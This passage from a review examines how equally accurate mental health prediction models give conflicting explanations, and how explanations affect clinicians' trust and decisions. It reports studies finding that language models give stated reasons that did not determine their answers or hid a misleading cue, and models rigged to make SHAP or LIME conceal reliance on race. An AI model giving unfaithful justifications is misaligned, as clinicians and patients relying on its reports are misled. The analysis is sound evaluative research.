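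In simulations where they knew the true importance of each input, Donnelly and colleagues found that intervals based on this distribution contained the true value about 95% of the time. Each method they compared it with missed the true value almost every time for at least one input. The main drawback is that researchers must find the whole Rashomon set, which in 2023 was possible only for decision trees and linear models, including logistic regression. No equivalent guarantee exists for a neural network trained on speech.

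### Evidence from mental health data

Pendyala and Kim (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Machine Learning Models*, trained 11 kinds of model on a survey about mental health in the technology industry. Five had an accuracy between 84.4% and 85.4%. The published percentages imply a test group of 378 people, 199 of them positive cases, so these five made between 55 and 59 errors each. A decision tree and a logistic regression each made 58 errors, but they made different kinds of errors.

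| Model | Cases missed | False positives | People flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 9 | 49 | 239 |
| Logistic regression | 21 | 37 | 215 |

The tree flagged 24 more people, so the two models must have given different results for at least 24 people, or 6% of the test group. Accuracy is no basis for choosing between them, but a service that worries more about missed cases than unnecessary interviews has good reason to prefer the tree.

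Pendyala and Kim also explained all 11 models with SHAP and LIME. They conclude that accuracy and similar measures were high even when models relied on an "unsound ranking of the features", which supports Breiman's warning. They also report that most of the algorithms produced similarly explainable results, so the study is not evidence of widespread disagreement. The results table needs checking because the decision tree and a support vector machine have identical figures to four decimal places, as do two much less accurate models. Different algorithms can make the same predictions, but the matching figures could also be the result of a copying error.

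A larger study shows how correlated inputs can change an explanation. In *Key factors and serial mediation analysis of anxiety and depression*, Jiang, Zhang and Jiang (2026) surveyed 9,796 students in the Chinese city of Harbin and counted a score of 5 or more on the PHQ-9 or GAD-7 as positive. They analyzed the data with logistic regression and LightGBM, a tree-based method like XGBoost. Poor sleep ranked first in both analyses. Both also linked childhood mistreatment and family conflict to higher risk, and social support to lower risk.

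The regression and the LightGBM model gave different weight to family closeness. Students who screened positive for depression had an average closeness score of 67, compared with 76 for the others. Yet in the regression, closeness had an odds ratio of 1.000 for depression, meaning that it added nothing once the other answers were known. In the LightGBM model, closeness contributed noticeably to the estimates.

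Much of this difference probably comes from the overlap between closeness and the other family questions. Jiang and colleagues report a variance inflation factor of 5.9 for closeness, meaning the other inputs account for 83% of its variation. This makes the margin of error around its regression weight about 2.4 times as wide as it would be if closeness were unrelated to them. The weight reflects only what closeness adds to the other inputs, and the overlap leaves it little to add. LightGBM can use closeness in one tree and family communication in the next, and SHAP then assigns importance to both.

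Age showed the opposite pattern, with a statistically significant effect in the regression but little influence in SHAP. The two methods hardly disagree here, because age's effect is also small in the regression. By the regression's weights, a student about two years older than another has 14% lower odds of screening positive for depression, while a typical difference in sleep problems multiplies the odds by about 2.5. With nearly 10,000 students, even a small effect can be statistically significant.

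Jiang and colleagues rightly say that significance and predictive importance differ, and they treat the two analyses as complementary. But they changed both the model and the measure of importance, so nobody can tell how much of the difference between the results is a Rashomon effect. It is also unclear whether the two models are equally accurate. LightGBM had AUCs of 0.94 to 0.96 for depression, but the researchers describe the regression's fit with a statistic that cannot be compared with an AUC. Calculating both models' AUCs and SHAP values on the same students would answer both questions.

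Some findings do hold across models. *Prospective prediction of first onset of major depressive disorder in midlife* compared logistic regression, a variant of it that penalises large weights, and two models built from many decision trees. Each used a different set of inputs, but neuroticism, a tendency towards worry and negative emotion, ranked first in all four when the researchers shuffled one input at a time to measure its importance. Age and sex also mattered in all four. Four models are only a small sample of the possible good models, but a clinician has more reason to trust a predictor that ranks consistently across them than one that appears in a single model's chart.

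### When a small loss of accuracy is not equality

Inputs can matter to a model even when removing them barely changes its accuracy. Researchers sometimes conclude otherwise, and a study of psychotic disorders shows how that conclusion can be wrong. Marafino, Kline-Simon and colleagues (2026), in *Development and validation of a machine learning model to identify individuals*, used the records of 406,268 people aged 15 to 29 in a Californian health system. At each primary care visit, their model estimated the chance of a first diagnosis of a psychotic disorder within a year. Such a diagnosis followed only 0.19% of visits.

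Most of the inputs were words and phrases from clinicians' notes. Of these terms, "psychiatrist" ranked as the most influential by SHAP, so the model may have been finding people whom a clinician had already noticed. The researchers therefore removed the terms related to the use of psychiatric services and retrained the model. The AUC fell from 0.827 (95% confidence interval 0.799 to 0.853) to 0.801 (0.772 to 0.830). They describe the difference as not significant and conclude that these terms were not major drivers of the predictions.

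The result shows that a model can do fairly well without the highest-ranked term, presumably because other words in the notes carry some of the same information. It does not show that the two models are equally accurate. A non-significant difference means that the data are compatible with no difference, but they may also be compatible with a loss that matters. Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier, at a specificity of 0.85, a fall in AUC from 0.827 to 0.801 would lower sensitivity from about 62% to 56%, so the model would miss five or six more of every 100 future cases.

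To show that two models are equally good for practical purposes, researchers should decide in advance how large a loss they would accept, for example 0.01 AUC. They should then calculate a confidence interval for the difference between the models and check that all of it lies within that limit. Comparing the models' separate intervals is less reliable because both models were tested on the same patients, so their errors tend to rise and fall together. Marafino and colleagues also interpret overlapping intervals inconsistently, since they say that their model outperformed a simpler one with an AUC of 0.791, although those two intervals overlap as well.

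Even if the models had been equally accurate, the test could not have shown that the original model made little use of the service terms, because the retrained model may have used close substitutes, as with models A and B. Shuffling the terms in the original model, without retraining it, would have tested its dependence on them more directly.

### What a service can do about it

The most direct remedy is to report the disagreement. Marx and colleagues want developers to publish ambiguity and discrepancy as they publish error rates, and suggest that people with conflicting results might get the more favourable one. In screening, that could mean offering an interview to anyone flagged by either model. In the invented example, this requires 400 interviews instead of 350 and finds 230 cases instead of 215. The service would have to decide whether 15 more cases are worth 50 more interviews, a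 choice it would not know it had if it saw only one model's results.

Reporting how much equally accurate models conflict is useful only if the search for those models is thorough. When Marx and colleagues used ordinary software to train 1,100 variants of logistic regression on the COMPAS data, they found an ambiguity of 10% and a discrepancy of 7%, compared with 44% and 17% from an exact search. A developer who tries only a few models can therefore underestimate the conflict.

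Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, argues for giving users a set of explanations, and begins with a simulation in which explanations differ even without correlated inputs. Li generated 10,000 credit scores from a simple formula with four independent inputs, then trained five kinds of model that all predicted the scores accurately. Their average SHAP values differed from the correct ones and from each other. All five models ranked the two most influential inputs correctly, but two models reversed the order of the other two inputs. Li expects larger differences with more complex data, which is plausible, but the simulation mainly suggests that users should give little weight to small differences in rank.

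Another option is to average the models. With the probabilities above, the average of models A and B for the man with debts is 36%, much closer to the true 30% than 61% or 12%. With a cut-off of 50%, the averaged model flags only people with both problems, so it is as accurate as model C. Averaging the explanations works less well. For a patient with both problems, model A's explanation gives 32 percentage points to strain and model B's gives 32 to loneliness, so the averaged explanation gives 16 to each. The GP would at least see both problems, but would not learn that either one alone is enough for an equally accurate prediction. Showing the separate results alongside the average is more informative, and Cavus and colleagues examined a whole Rashomon set this way in their Brazilian survey.

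A service could instead choose the most readable model in the set. Rudin treats the Rashomon effect partly as an opportunity, because a large set of good models is more likely to include a simple one. Marx and colleagues cite earlier research by Semenova and Rudin that uses the size of the set to identify problems on which simple models perform well. This strengthens the case for interpretable models, but the simplest model's explanation is no more likely than the others to be the right account of why people are depressed. Readability also can't settle the choice between models A and B, which are equally readable, so someone still has to make it.

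A service can choose between equally accurate models based on other goals. It might prefer a model whose inputs patients report more reliably, or one that misses fewer cases. It could also look for a good model that does not use a sensitive input. When Marafino and colleagues included demographic data, Black race ranked sixth among the inputs to their psychosis model, and a service might want to know whether a model could do without that input. Other inputs could still stand in for race, so the service would also have to compare error rates between groups. Marx and colleagues support choosing on such grounds when the goals are genuine, but found that more than one model may remain. After they selected the COMPAS models with the smallest racial gap in accuracy, 102 competing models were left.

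### Using explanations to tell models apart

Explanations might show how two equally accurate models differ, but only if differences between the explanations reflect differences between the models. Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, tested this on house price and wine quality data. They trained 85 models on each dataset and kept those whose error was within 15% of the best model's, which left 16 for house prices and 27 for wine quality.

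They then compared the models in pairs. SHAP ranked different inputs first for the two models in 10% to 12% of comparisons. If such a difference is real, changing an input should move the estimate more in the model for which SHAP ranked it first than in the other. That did not happen in 66% to 76% of these cases, which is close to the rate for random explanations. Spieker and colleagues conclude that differences between explanations in a Rashomon set often come from the explanation method rather than the models. In contrast, LIME gave nearly all the models the same top input, and the researchers could not tell whether that input really dominated or LIME had hidden the differences.

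A clinician who sees two different SHAP charts should therefore not assume that the models work differently. How far this applies to depression is uncertain, because the datasets were small and simple and, as the researchers note, showed an unusually weak Rashomon effect. Their test also changes one input while holding the others fixed, which can produce combinations of values that no real person could have.

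Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, object to tests of that kind. They argue that an explanation should change when models use their inputs differently for realistic cases, but not when they differ only on unrealistic ones. Their own test, AXE, checks whether the inputs that an explanation ranks highest are enough to predict the model's output, using the model's predictions for real people with similar values of those inputs.

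In tests on models of credit and crime that based their decisions on race or gender, but had been altered to make SHAP or LIME produce false explanations, AXE scored the correct explanation above the false ones in every comparison. Two tests based on changing the inputs failed in half of their comparisons. This makes AXE useful for catching a developer who hides what a model bases its decisions on.

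Wrong explanations are harder to detect when symptoms are correlated. For model A, the correct explanation, strain, predicts the model's output for all 1,000 people and would score 1.00. The wrong explanation, loneliness, predicts it for everyone except the 100 people with only one of the two problems, so it would score 0.90. The gap was much wider in the experiments by Rawal and colleagues, where the false explanations scored no more than 0.77. If strain and loneliness always occurred together, both explanations would score 1.00, and no test limited to realistic cases could tell them apart.

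### Testing at another site

Data from elsewhere can reveal differences between models that are equally accurate in the original town, provided that the inputs are less closely correlated there. For example, a second town might have the same rate of depression in each of the four groups, but many more people with money problems who are not lonely.

| Circumstances | People | With depression |
|---|---|---|
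| Financial strain and loneliness | 90 | 60 |
| Financial strain only | 300 | 90 |
| Loneliness only | 100 | 30 |
| Neither | 510 | 51 |

Model A is now correct for 68% of people and model B for 76%. A health service choosing a model for this town should prefer model B, but could not have learned this from the original data. None of the mental health studies above that compared models this closely included such a test. Marafino and colleagues, for example, tested both versions of their model on other patients of the same health system.

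In both towns, 30% of people with financial strain alone have depression, and so do 30% of people with loneliness alone. Model B does better in the second town only because strain without loneliness is common there and most people in that position are not depressed. Model A would do better in a town where loneliness without strain was common. Model B's better performance in the second town therefore does not show that loneliness causes depression and strain does not. To find out whether relieving either problem reduces depression, researchers would have to relieve it for some people and not others, for example in a trial of debt advice.

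## How explanations are put into terms clinicians use

A service that uses a risk model has to show its staff why the model gave a particular result. A chart of SHAP values for dozens of inputs is hard to use in a short appointment. Developers can build the model around scores that clinicians already know, or they can translate the attributions into symptoms or prose afterwards. Translation can introduce errors, so that the explanation no longer matches the model.

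### A model built from questionnaire scores

Internetpsykiatrien, a free online clinic in the Region of Southern Denmark, offers cognitive behavioural therapy to adults anywhere in the country. People refer themselves and fill in questionnaires, which a psychologist reads before interviewing them. The clinic then chooses a treatment for depression, panic disorder, social phobia or a specific phobia, such as a fear of heights. *An Interpretable Model With Probabilistic Integrated Scoring for Mental Health Treatment Prediction* (Kelly, Jensen and colleagues, 2025) presents the Probabilistic Integrated Scoring Model (PrISM), which is designed to predict that choice.

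PrISM has 91 inputs. Most are answers to single questions from the PHQ-9, the GAD-7 and questionnaires on social anxiety, panic and phobias. The others include education, alcohol use, source of income, earlier diagnoses and the treatment the person applied for. The model first combines the answers to each questionnaire into a score:

score = w₁ × answer₁ + w₂ × answer₂ + …

In an ordinary PHQ-9 total, every weight *w* is 1. PrISM learns its weights from the data, and none can be negative. Kelly and colleagues call the result a pseudo-sum score. The model then multiplies each score and background fact by a further weight for each condition, adds up the results to a sum *s* for that condition, and turns the four sums into probabilities:

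P(condition) = e^s for that condition / total of e^s for all four conditions

If the sums are 1.5 for panic disorder, 1.0 for depression, 0 for social phobia and −1 for specific phobia, the probabilities are 52%, 32%, 12% and 4%. Because the probabilities always add up to 100%, PrISM cannot indicate that a person has none of the four conditions or needs a different service. It helps to sort patients among treatments rather than to find people who are ill.

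To explain a prediction, the interface shows each score multiplied by its weight. These products are part of the model's own calculation, so PrISM needs no post-hoc explanation. Kelly and colleagues describe a patient with a PHQ-9 score of 15, a GAD-7 score of 17 and moderate panic symptoms. The panic score counted most towards a prediction of panic disorder, and the social anxiety score counted most against it. A psychologist can also ask why the model gave depression as a possibility, and can open any score to see which answers contributed most to it.

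However, the familiar names can mislead. PrISM's version of the GAD-7 score depends almost entirely on two of the seven items, trouble relaxing and being unable to stop worrying. Someone who answers 3 to both and 0 to the rest has a GAD-7 total of 6, as does someone who answers 2 to the items on nervousness, restlessness and irritability and 0 to the rest. PrISM gives the first person a high anxiety score and the second almost none, so a psychologist who mistook the bar on the chart for the usual total would misread both.

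Kelly and colleagues trained PrISM on 801 patients and tested it on 267 others.

| Clinic's choice | PrISM: depression | PrISM: panic | PrISM: social phobia | PrISM: specific phobia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 72 | 8 | 9 | 0 |
| Panic disorder | 10 | 69 | 8 | 3 |
| Social phobia | 13 | 5 | 45 | 1 |
| Specific phobia | 0 | 2 | 1 | 21 |

The model matched the clinic's choice for 207 patients, or 78%. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its match rates for each condition, was 0.79. Some mismatches may have occurred because the psychologists had interviewed the patients and read what they wrote in their own words, while PrISM had no access to either source. Some of the clinic's choices may also have been wrong.

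PrISM is also subject to the Rashomon effect. When Kelly and colleagues trained it 30 times, the PHQ-9 score was the strongest reason for predicting depression in 21 versions, and an earlier diagnosis of depression was the strongest in the other nine. They acknowledge that similar patients might get different explanations after the clinic retrains the model, which could confuse clinicians.

### Showing how sure the model is

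PrISM makes each prediction 100 times. On every run, each connection in the model has a 5% chance of being switched off, so the probabilities vary between runs. If the probability of panic disorder is between 70% and 80% on nearly every run, the prediction does not depend much on any one connection. If it ranges from 30% to 80%, the psychologist should be more careful.

The interface shows the 100 results for each condition as a violin plot, which is widest where most of the results lie. For the patient with panic symptoms, the plots for panic disorder and depression overlapped, suggesting that either treatment was plausible.

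This method captures only part of the uncertainty. If a patient mentioned something important in a text that the model never received, the shape will not widen to reflect it. A model can also be wrong on all 100 runs. Researchers still have to test whether the shapes widen as they should for patients unlike those in PrISM's training data.

### What the clinic's psychologists relied on

In *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, Kelly (2025) interviewed five of the nine psychologists who screen patients at the clinic. The psychologists tried a prototype on the records of four invented patients, judging each case themselves before asking for the model's prediction.

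The psychologists relied most on the violin plots. They mixed up the words "confidence" and "uncertainty" but read the shapes correctly, and one said that cases with too much overlap should go to the whole team. They also used the lists of reasons for and against each condition, and found the questionnaire scores easy to follow. One warned that the bar chart of totals could mislead, because the maximum score is 80 on the social anxiety questionnaire but only 27 on the PHQ-9.

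The explanations helped most with a man who was afraid of bridges and heights. His questionnaire totals were all low, and the psychologists found him hard to assess. PrISM predicted a specific phobia, mainly because he had reported having one. Several psychologists had missed that answer, but they could check it in the record at once. The psychologists were less comfortable when an explanation included a demographic fact and they could not see how it related to the condition.

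All five psychologists considered the lack of patients' own writing a serious gap. One said that such writing gave screeners most of their information. It may be the only place where a patient mentions suicidal thoughts or a problem that the clinic does not treat. The psychologists would let the model send clear cases straight to an interview if it took suicide risk into account, but they would not let it diagnose anyone. One was comfortable as long as the model "confirms and does not reject".

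Clinicians can correct a wrong acceptance at the interview, but not a wrong rejection. Wrong acceptances still cause problems, though. One psychologist described patients who open up for an hour and then learn that the clinic cannot help them because of something they had already stated in their application.

The interviews are weak evidence that PrISM deserves even this much trust. The psychologists saw no figures on its accuracy, and Kelly, who had designed the model, also conducted the interviews, which may have made the psychologists more polite about it. One psychologist trusted the model more after finding that it agreed with them. Another, undecided about a case, adopted the model's prediction early on. Kelly recognises that early agreement may encourage confirmation bias.

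### Explanations grouped by symptom

PrISM can use questionnaire scores because its inputs are questionnaires. With a recorded interview, SHAP produces a value for each word, and a list of words such as "always" and "people" means little to a clinician. Fong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CHiRPE*, worked with clinicians on better formats. Their system predicts the risk of psychosis, not depression or anxiety, but anyone who wants to explain a model of spoken interviews faces the same problem. They developed it with 944 interview transcripts from 24 clinics in several countries. It works in four steps:

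1. Software divides the transcript into 15 groups of symptoms, such as suspiciousness or ideas of guilt, by matching the interviewer's questions to a standard list.
2. A language model summarises each part in the third person.
3. A second, smaller language model classifies each summary as high-risk or healthy, and the majority decides the result.
4. Software calculates SHAP values for the words and averages them for each group of symptoms.

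The system classified about 91% of the test interviews correctly. The published percentages are consistent with a test set of 171 interviews, 140 of them with high-risk people, so labelling everyone high-risk would have been right 82% of the time. Two versions of the classifier each got 156 interviews right, but one missed 11 high-risk people and wrongly flagged 4 of the 31 healthy people, while the other missed 2 and wrongly flagged 13.

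Fong and colleagues then asked 28 psychiatrists, psychologists and trained research assistants to rate seven formats from 1 (not interpretable) to 5 (very interpretable).

| Format | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Bar chart of single words | 2.18 |
| Transcript with words highlighted | 2.50 |
| Bar chart of symptom groups | 3.71 |
| One written summary | 4.08 |
| Several written summaries | 4.21 |
| Most influential sentences | 4.25 |
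| Symptom chart with one written summary | 4.32 |

The clinicians clearly preferred symptoms and sentences to single words as explanations. The four highest-rated formats did not differ significantly from one another. In their comments, some clinicians asked for bullet points instead of paragraphs, and one was unsure whether the model had received the whole transcript or only a summary.

These ratings show which formats clinicians found clear, but a clear explanation can be wrong. A language model wrote the summaries, and an automatic check found that 6.76% of their statements contradicted the source. If such errors occur independently, about one in five three-statement summaries would contain at least one. The influential sentences avoid this risk because they come directly from the text the classifier read, and they scored almost as well as the best format, so they may be the better choice.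 However, they are not the patient's own words, since the classifier reads summaries.

The symptom chart has a different weakness. It averages positive and negative values, which can cancel out, so a group of symptoms with strong evidence in both directions can look unimportant.

### Language models that rewrite attributions

In *From Explainability to Action*, Kandala, Moharir and Nayak (2025) propose a larger role for language models in explaining risk estimates. They argue that a SHAP plot just gives a psychiatrist with 15 minutes per patient more data to interpret. A language model would instead use the SHAP or LIME values, the patient's history and passages from clinical guidelines to write a short summary of what the risk model found, why, on what evidence and how confidently. They have not tested the system in a trial, and they acknowledge that a language model may invent justifications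 or misrepresent the risk model's reasoning.

The rewriting can introduce errors even when every number is right. For the invented patient whose SHAP values were 0.20 for insomnia and 0.15 for financial strain, a language model might write, "Insomnia and money worries are driving her depression." The sentence lists the two factors in the correct order, but it presents attributions as causes and assumes she is depressed. Adding a guideline passage about insomnia and depression would make the claim look better supported, even though the passage has nothing to do with how the risk model reached its estimate.

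*Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) distinguishes plausible explanations, which convince the reader, from faithful ones, which reflect how the model reached its output. To check faithfulness, the study splits the language model's text into single claims and compares each with a source. For the patient above, the source would be the list of SHAP values. The claim that insomnia raised the estimate more than financial strain would pass, and the claim about what is driving her depression would fail. A summary that passes can still mislead if the SHAP values misrepresent the risk model.

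### Language models that assess symptoms themselves

A language model can also read an interview, rate the patient's symptoms and give reasons for its ratings, without a separate risk model. *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment* (Lenz, Naamanka and colleagues, 2026) compared ten language models with 108 clinicians, most of them early in their careers. The clinicians watched videos of an actor playing patients with depression, mania and schizophrenia, while the models received transcripts. Both groups rated 100 symptoms as present, absent or impossible to assess. Three senior psychiatrists agreed on the correct ratings.

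GPT-5.1 was one of the two most accurate of the ten models tested, though newer models have since overtaken it. It got 72% of the ratings right, compared with an average of 68% for the clinicians. For depression, the figures were 81% and 79%. None of the differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The comparison probably favors GPT-5.1, because the researchers chose it using the same three interviews. The clinicians were also more accurate as a group than individually. Their most common answer was wrong for 69 of the 300 ratings, compared with 84 for GPT-5.1.

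Clinicians and GPT-5.1 made different kinds of mistakes. Clinicians tended to rate a symptom as present or absent when the interview did not give enough information. GPT-5.1 more often rated an absent symptom as impossible to assess, partly because a transcript does not show restlessness or a blank expression. Because their mistakes differ, GPT-5.1 might be useful as a second opinion. In a simulation, Lenz and colleagues used it to settle disagreements between pairs of clinicians about the depression interview. It chose correctly 69% of the time, compared with 63% for a board-certified clinician and 42% for a random choice between the two answers.

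Results from other studies vary. In *Using Large Language Models to Measure Symptom Severity Scores*, a 2026 study of people at risk of schizophrenia, a model agreed with clinicians about as well as human raters agree with each other. It typically did better with semi-structured interviews than with open conversations. The best of 11 models in *Evaluating large language models for assessment of psychosis risk* (2026) correctly flagged 93% of the people at high risk (sensitivity 0.93) but also wrongly flagged 42% of those who were not (specificity 0.58). Most errors came from treating ordinary experiences as symptoms.

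*Feasibility study on a noninvasive assessment of ALS patient emotional state* (2026) reported worse results in patients with ALS, a fatal nerve disease. The researchers ran each transcript twice. The two scores for a question could differ by at most 4 points, and they differed by more than 2 on at least one question in 20% of cases with Claude, 40% with ChatGPT and 80% with Gemini. A clinician who saw only one run would not know that another might give a different score.

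Models may also classify facts differently from clinicians. Practitioners who helped design the system in *A Large Language Model–Based System for Depression Symptom Identification* (2026) saw social withdrawal and money problems as indirect signs of depression, a kind of judgement its first version did not fully capture. Like the Danish psychologists, they wanted risk assessment to stay with people.

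### Whether the stated reasons determined the answer

GPT-5.1 wrote a short justification for each of its ratings, but Lenz and colleagues did not test whether the justifications reflected how it reached them. Ringwald, Taxali and colleagues (2026) caution in *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries* that a model's stated rationale is not direct evidence of how it reached a rating. A language model produces its reasons the same way it produces any other text, so they can sound right whether or not they affected the answer.

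One way to test a stated reason is to remove it and ask again. Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, did this with six mostly small models and 150 questions from a US medical licensing exam. Each model answered a question and named the clinical concepts behind its answer. The researchers deleted one concept at a time from the question and calculated:

faithfulness = concepts whose removal changed the answer / concepts named

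The average was 23.3%, or about one concept in four. For symptoms it was 19.2%, which is worrying for psychiatry, where symptoms are most of the evidence. Pairs of models chose the same answer 81% of the time, but the concepts they named overlapped by only 9%.

The 23.3% figure probably understates how many of the concepts mattered. Suppose a patient reports low mood, loss of interest, guilt and early waking, and a model outputs "depression". Deleting guilt from the report will not change the output, because the other three symptoms still support it, even if the model gave guilt some weight. Correct answers may have more evidence behind them, which could also explain why faithfulness was lower for them (21%) than for wrong answers (40%). Bolla and colleagues instead suspect that the models used shortcuts and generated justifications afterwards.

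Chance could push the figure the other way, because some answers might have changed even if nothing had been deleted. When the researchers repeated the same question, the models were consistent in only 73% to 96% of runs, depending on the model. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) makes a similar objection to existing tests of faithfulness, which tend to treat a single run as definitive.

Other evidence supports both sides. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) cites experiments in which a misleading cue changed a model's answers although its explanations never mentioned the cue. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether reading a model's explanations helped a second model predict the first one's answers. The explanations helped for every model tested, and for the best ones they corrected about a third of the wrong predictions.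 But about 7% of the explanations from leading models and about 15% of those from small models were highly misleading.

The two kinds of result are compatible, because an explanation can be a useful guide to a model's behaviour even if some of the reasons in it did not affect the output. A clinician with one patient cannot tell which reasons those are. A service could find out how common they are by repeating the deletion test on its own transcripts, running the model many times on each version. If the model rates hopelessness as present in 19 of 20 runs on the full transcript but in only 6 of 20 without the sentence it quoted, the sentence affected the rating. If the count falls only to 18, the model may have ignored the sentence or found the same evidence elsewhere. The service could test which by deleting every similar remark too.

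## Whether explanations improve clinicians' decisions

Even a faithful explanation helps a patient only if it leads the clinician to a better decision. Studies of explanations measure whether clinicians trust the system more, whether they decide better, or whether their patients do better, and an improvement in one does not guarantee an improvement in the others. A GP may trust a screening model more after reading its explanations and still interview the same patients as before. A GP who finds more people with depression will not improve their health if none of them can get treatment.

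Clinicians who trust a model more do not always make better decisions, because its advice can be wrong. Researchers call accepting wrong advice over-reliance and rejecting correct advice under-reliance. An explanation that only makes clinicians more trusting will reduce under-reliance but increase over-reliance.

### An experiment with simulated advice

In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) asked 220 US clinicians, 195 of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for hypothetical patients with major depression. Each clinician saw 17 scenarios. Five came without advice, and 12 included a drug recommendation attributed to a machine-learning model. The researchers had chosen these recommendations themselves, making eight correct and four wrong.

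Each recommendation appeared in one of four conditions:

- no explanation;
- a placebo explanation, which gave only the patient's diagnostic codes as the basis for the advice;
- a feature-based explanation, which highlighted four facts from the patient's history, much like a short list of attributions;
- a set of experts' prescribing rules relevant to the patient, such as favouring sedating drugs for people with insomnia.

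To measure accuracy, five experts in psychiatric drugs rated 24 antidepressants for each patient as a best choice (1), a fair choice (0.5) or a worst choice (0). Clinicians' scores were the experts' most common rating for the drug they chose. Clinicians averaged 0.357 without advice and 0.356 with it. The simulated system would have scored 0.667 on its own, but only because the researchers had made two-thirds of its recommendations correct.

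The table shows the scores by type of explanation. The last column is an average that counts scores for correct advice twice, since correct advice was twice as common.

| Explanation | Correct advice | Wrong advice | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 | 0.36 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 | 0.34 |
| Feature-based | 0.397 | 0.262 | 0.35 |
| Prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 | 0.37 |

Clinicians' accuracy fell significantly below the unaided 0.357 only when wrong advice came with a feature-based explanation. Jacobs and colleagues conclude that explanations can make over-reliance worse. However, accuracy in that condition, 0.262, was not significantly lower than the 0.298 for wrong advice without an explanation, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The experiment better supports their other conclusion, that explanations did not protect clinicians from wrong advice.

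Under-reliance reduced accuracy much more. When the recommendations were correct, a clinician who always followed them would have scored 1, but the average was 0.384, not significantly better than with no advice. Clinicians who described themselves as extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug only 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those with no familiarity. Clinicians with greater familiarity also tended to be less accurate and more confident, and to rate the advice as more useful. Because clinicians who gave the advice higher ratings tended to follow it less, such ratings are a poor guide to whether a tool works.

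Clinicians' confidence was also a poor guide to how well they chose. They rated it 3.67 out of 5 both when they chose alone and when they had wrong advice with a feature-based explanation, the condition in which they did worst.

These results come from an online exercise with five patient descriptions, which the researchers reused under different names and ages. They presented each recommendation as coming from a different model, so clinicians could not learn from experience how reliable the advice was. They scored choices against the opinions of five experts, all from the north-eastern United States, rather than against whether a drug worked. Always choosing a drug the experts considered fair would have scored 0.5, well above what practising psychiatrists achieved. This may mean that the clinicians chose badly, or that the experts' ratings were an unusually strict test.

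### Why a plausible reason can make wrong advice persuasive

One of the wrong recommendations was venlafaxine for a patient with hypertensive heart disease, which makes the drug less suitable. Suppose the screen lists the patient's tiredness, age, poor concentration and previous failed treatment as reasons. A psychiatrist who checks the notes will find that all four are true, but this does not show that they justify venlafaxine, and the list leaves out the heart disease.

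The same thing can happen in screening. If a model has no input for bereavement, it may give a recently widowed man a low risk estimate for true and sensible reasons, such as his steady job and good sleep. No explanation of that estimate will include his wife's death.

People often do not look for such gaps. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites evidence that readers of long written explanations tend to believe plausible ones without closely checking their accuracy or logic. It suggests giving explanations mainly when a user's trust is low, which may reduce under-reliance without increasing over-reliance as much. Another possible remedy is to include reasons against a drug as well as for it, as in the prescribing rules that Jacobs and colleagues tested. Clinicians who saw these rules scored highest of the four groups when the advice was wrong, though the differences were not significant.

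A confidence score can also lead people to accept wrong advice. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, tested several levels of explanation with 28 health professionals who were assessing breast cancer cases. High confidence scores greatly increased trust but also made participants rely too much on the system and diagnose less accurately.

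An explanation can improve clinicians' decisions without helping them recognise the system's errors. Suppose a system is right about 80 of 100 patients, and clinicians accept 80% of its correct advice and 50% of its wrong advice. They make 64 correct decisions by accepting advice and 10 by rejecting it, or 74 in total. If an explanation raises both acceptance rates by five percentage points, the total rises to 77, although clinicians accept one more wrong recommendation. If the system is right about only 40 patients, the same change lowers the total from 62 to 61.

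In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16%, with a 95% confidence interval from no change to a 33% increase. The share of correct decisions rose by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the system presented its advice. The study found no clear difference between the explanations' effects on accepting correct and wrong advice. An experiment that reports only total accuracy can therefore make an explanation look more helpful than it would be with a model that is wrong more often.

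### Trust is easier to change than judgement

In *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust*, Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024) reviewed experiments and interviews with practising clinicians. They screened 778 articles published up to March 2023 and found only ten that measured how explanations affected trust. In five of these, explanations increased trust; in two, they raised or lowered it depending on the explanation; and in three, they had no clear effect. All ten had at least a moderate risk of bias, and none is listed as a mental health study.

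The review also shows that trust and accuracy can change separately. In one study it covers, Gaube and colleagues gave 223 doctors advice on chest and other X-rays, with or without marks showing the relevant area. The marks helped emergency and internal medicine doctors diagnose more accurately but had little effect on anyone's trust. In a study of 41 practitioners who prescribe chemotherapy, Naiseh and colleagues found that explanations made them more willing to accept advice but did not help them notice when it was wrong. In earlier interviews, some practitioners skipped explanations that were long or seemed redundant, while others used them to confirm what they already thought.

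Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that none of the ten studies tried to establish how much trust would be appropriate. At a minimum, clinicians should trust a prediction less when the system is less certain of it. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, explanations raised trust by 17.5%, but the average trust rating was almost identical for predictions with high certainty (6.95) and low certainty (6.96). Trust depended far more on whether the clinicians agreed with the diagnosis, averaging 7.55 when they did and 4.80 when they did not.

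Clinicians who have little trust in an AI system may still follow its wrong advice. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* describes an experiment in which an AI system wrongly classified some patients as highly sensitive to a drug. Most of the physicians gave those patients more doses and judged the drug more effective for them. Neither their general attitude to AI nor their view of the system's reliability made a detectable difference.

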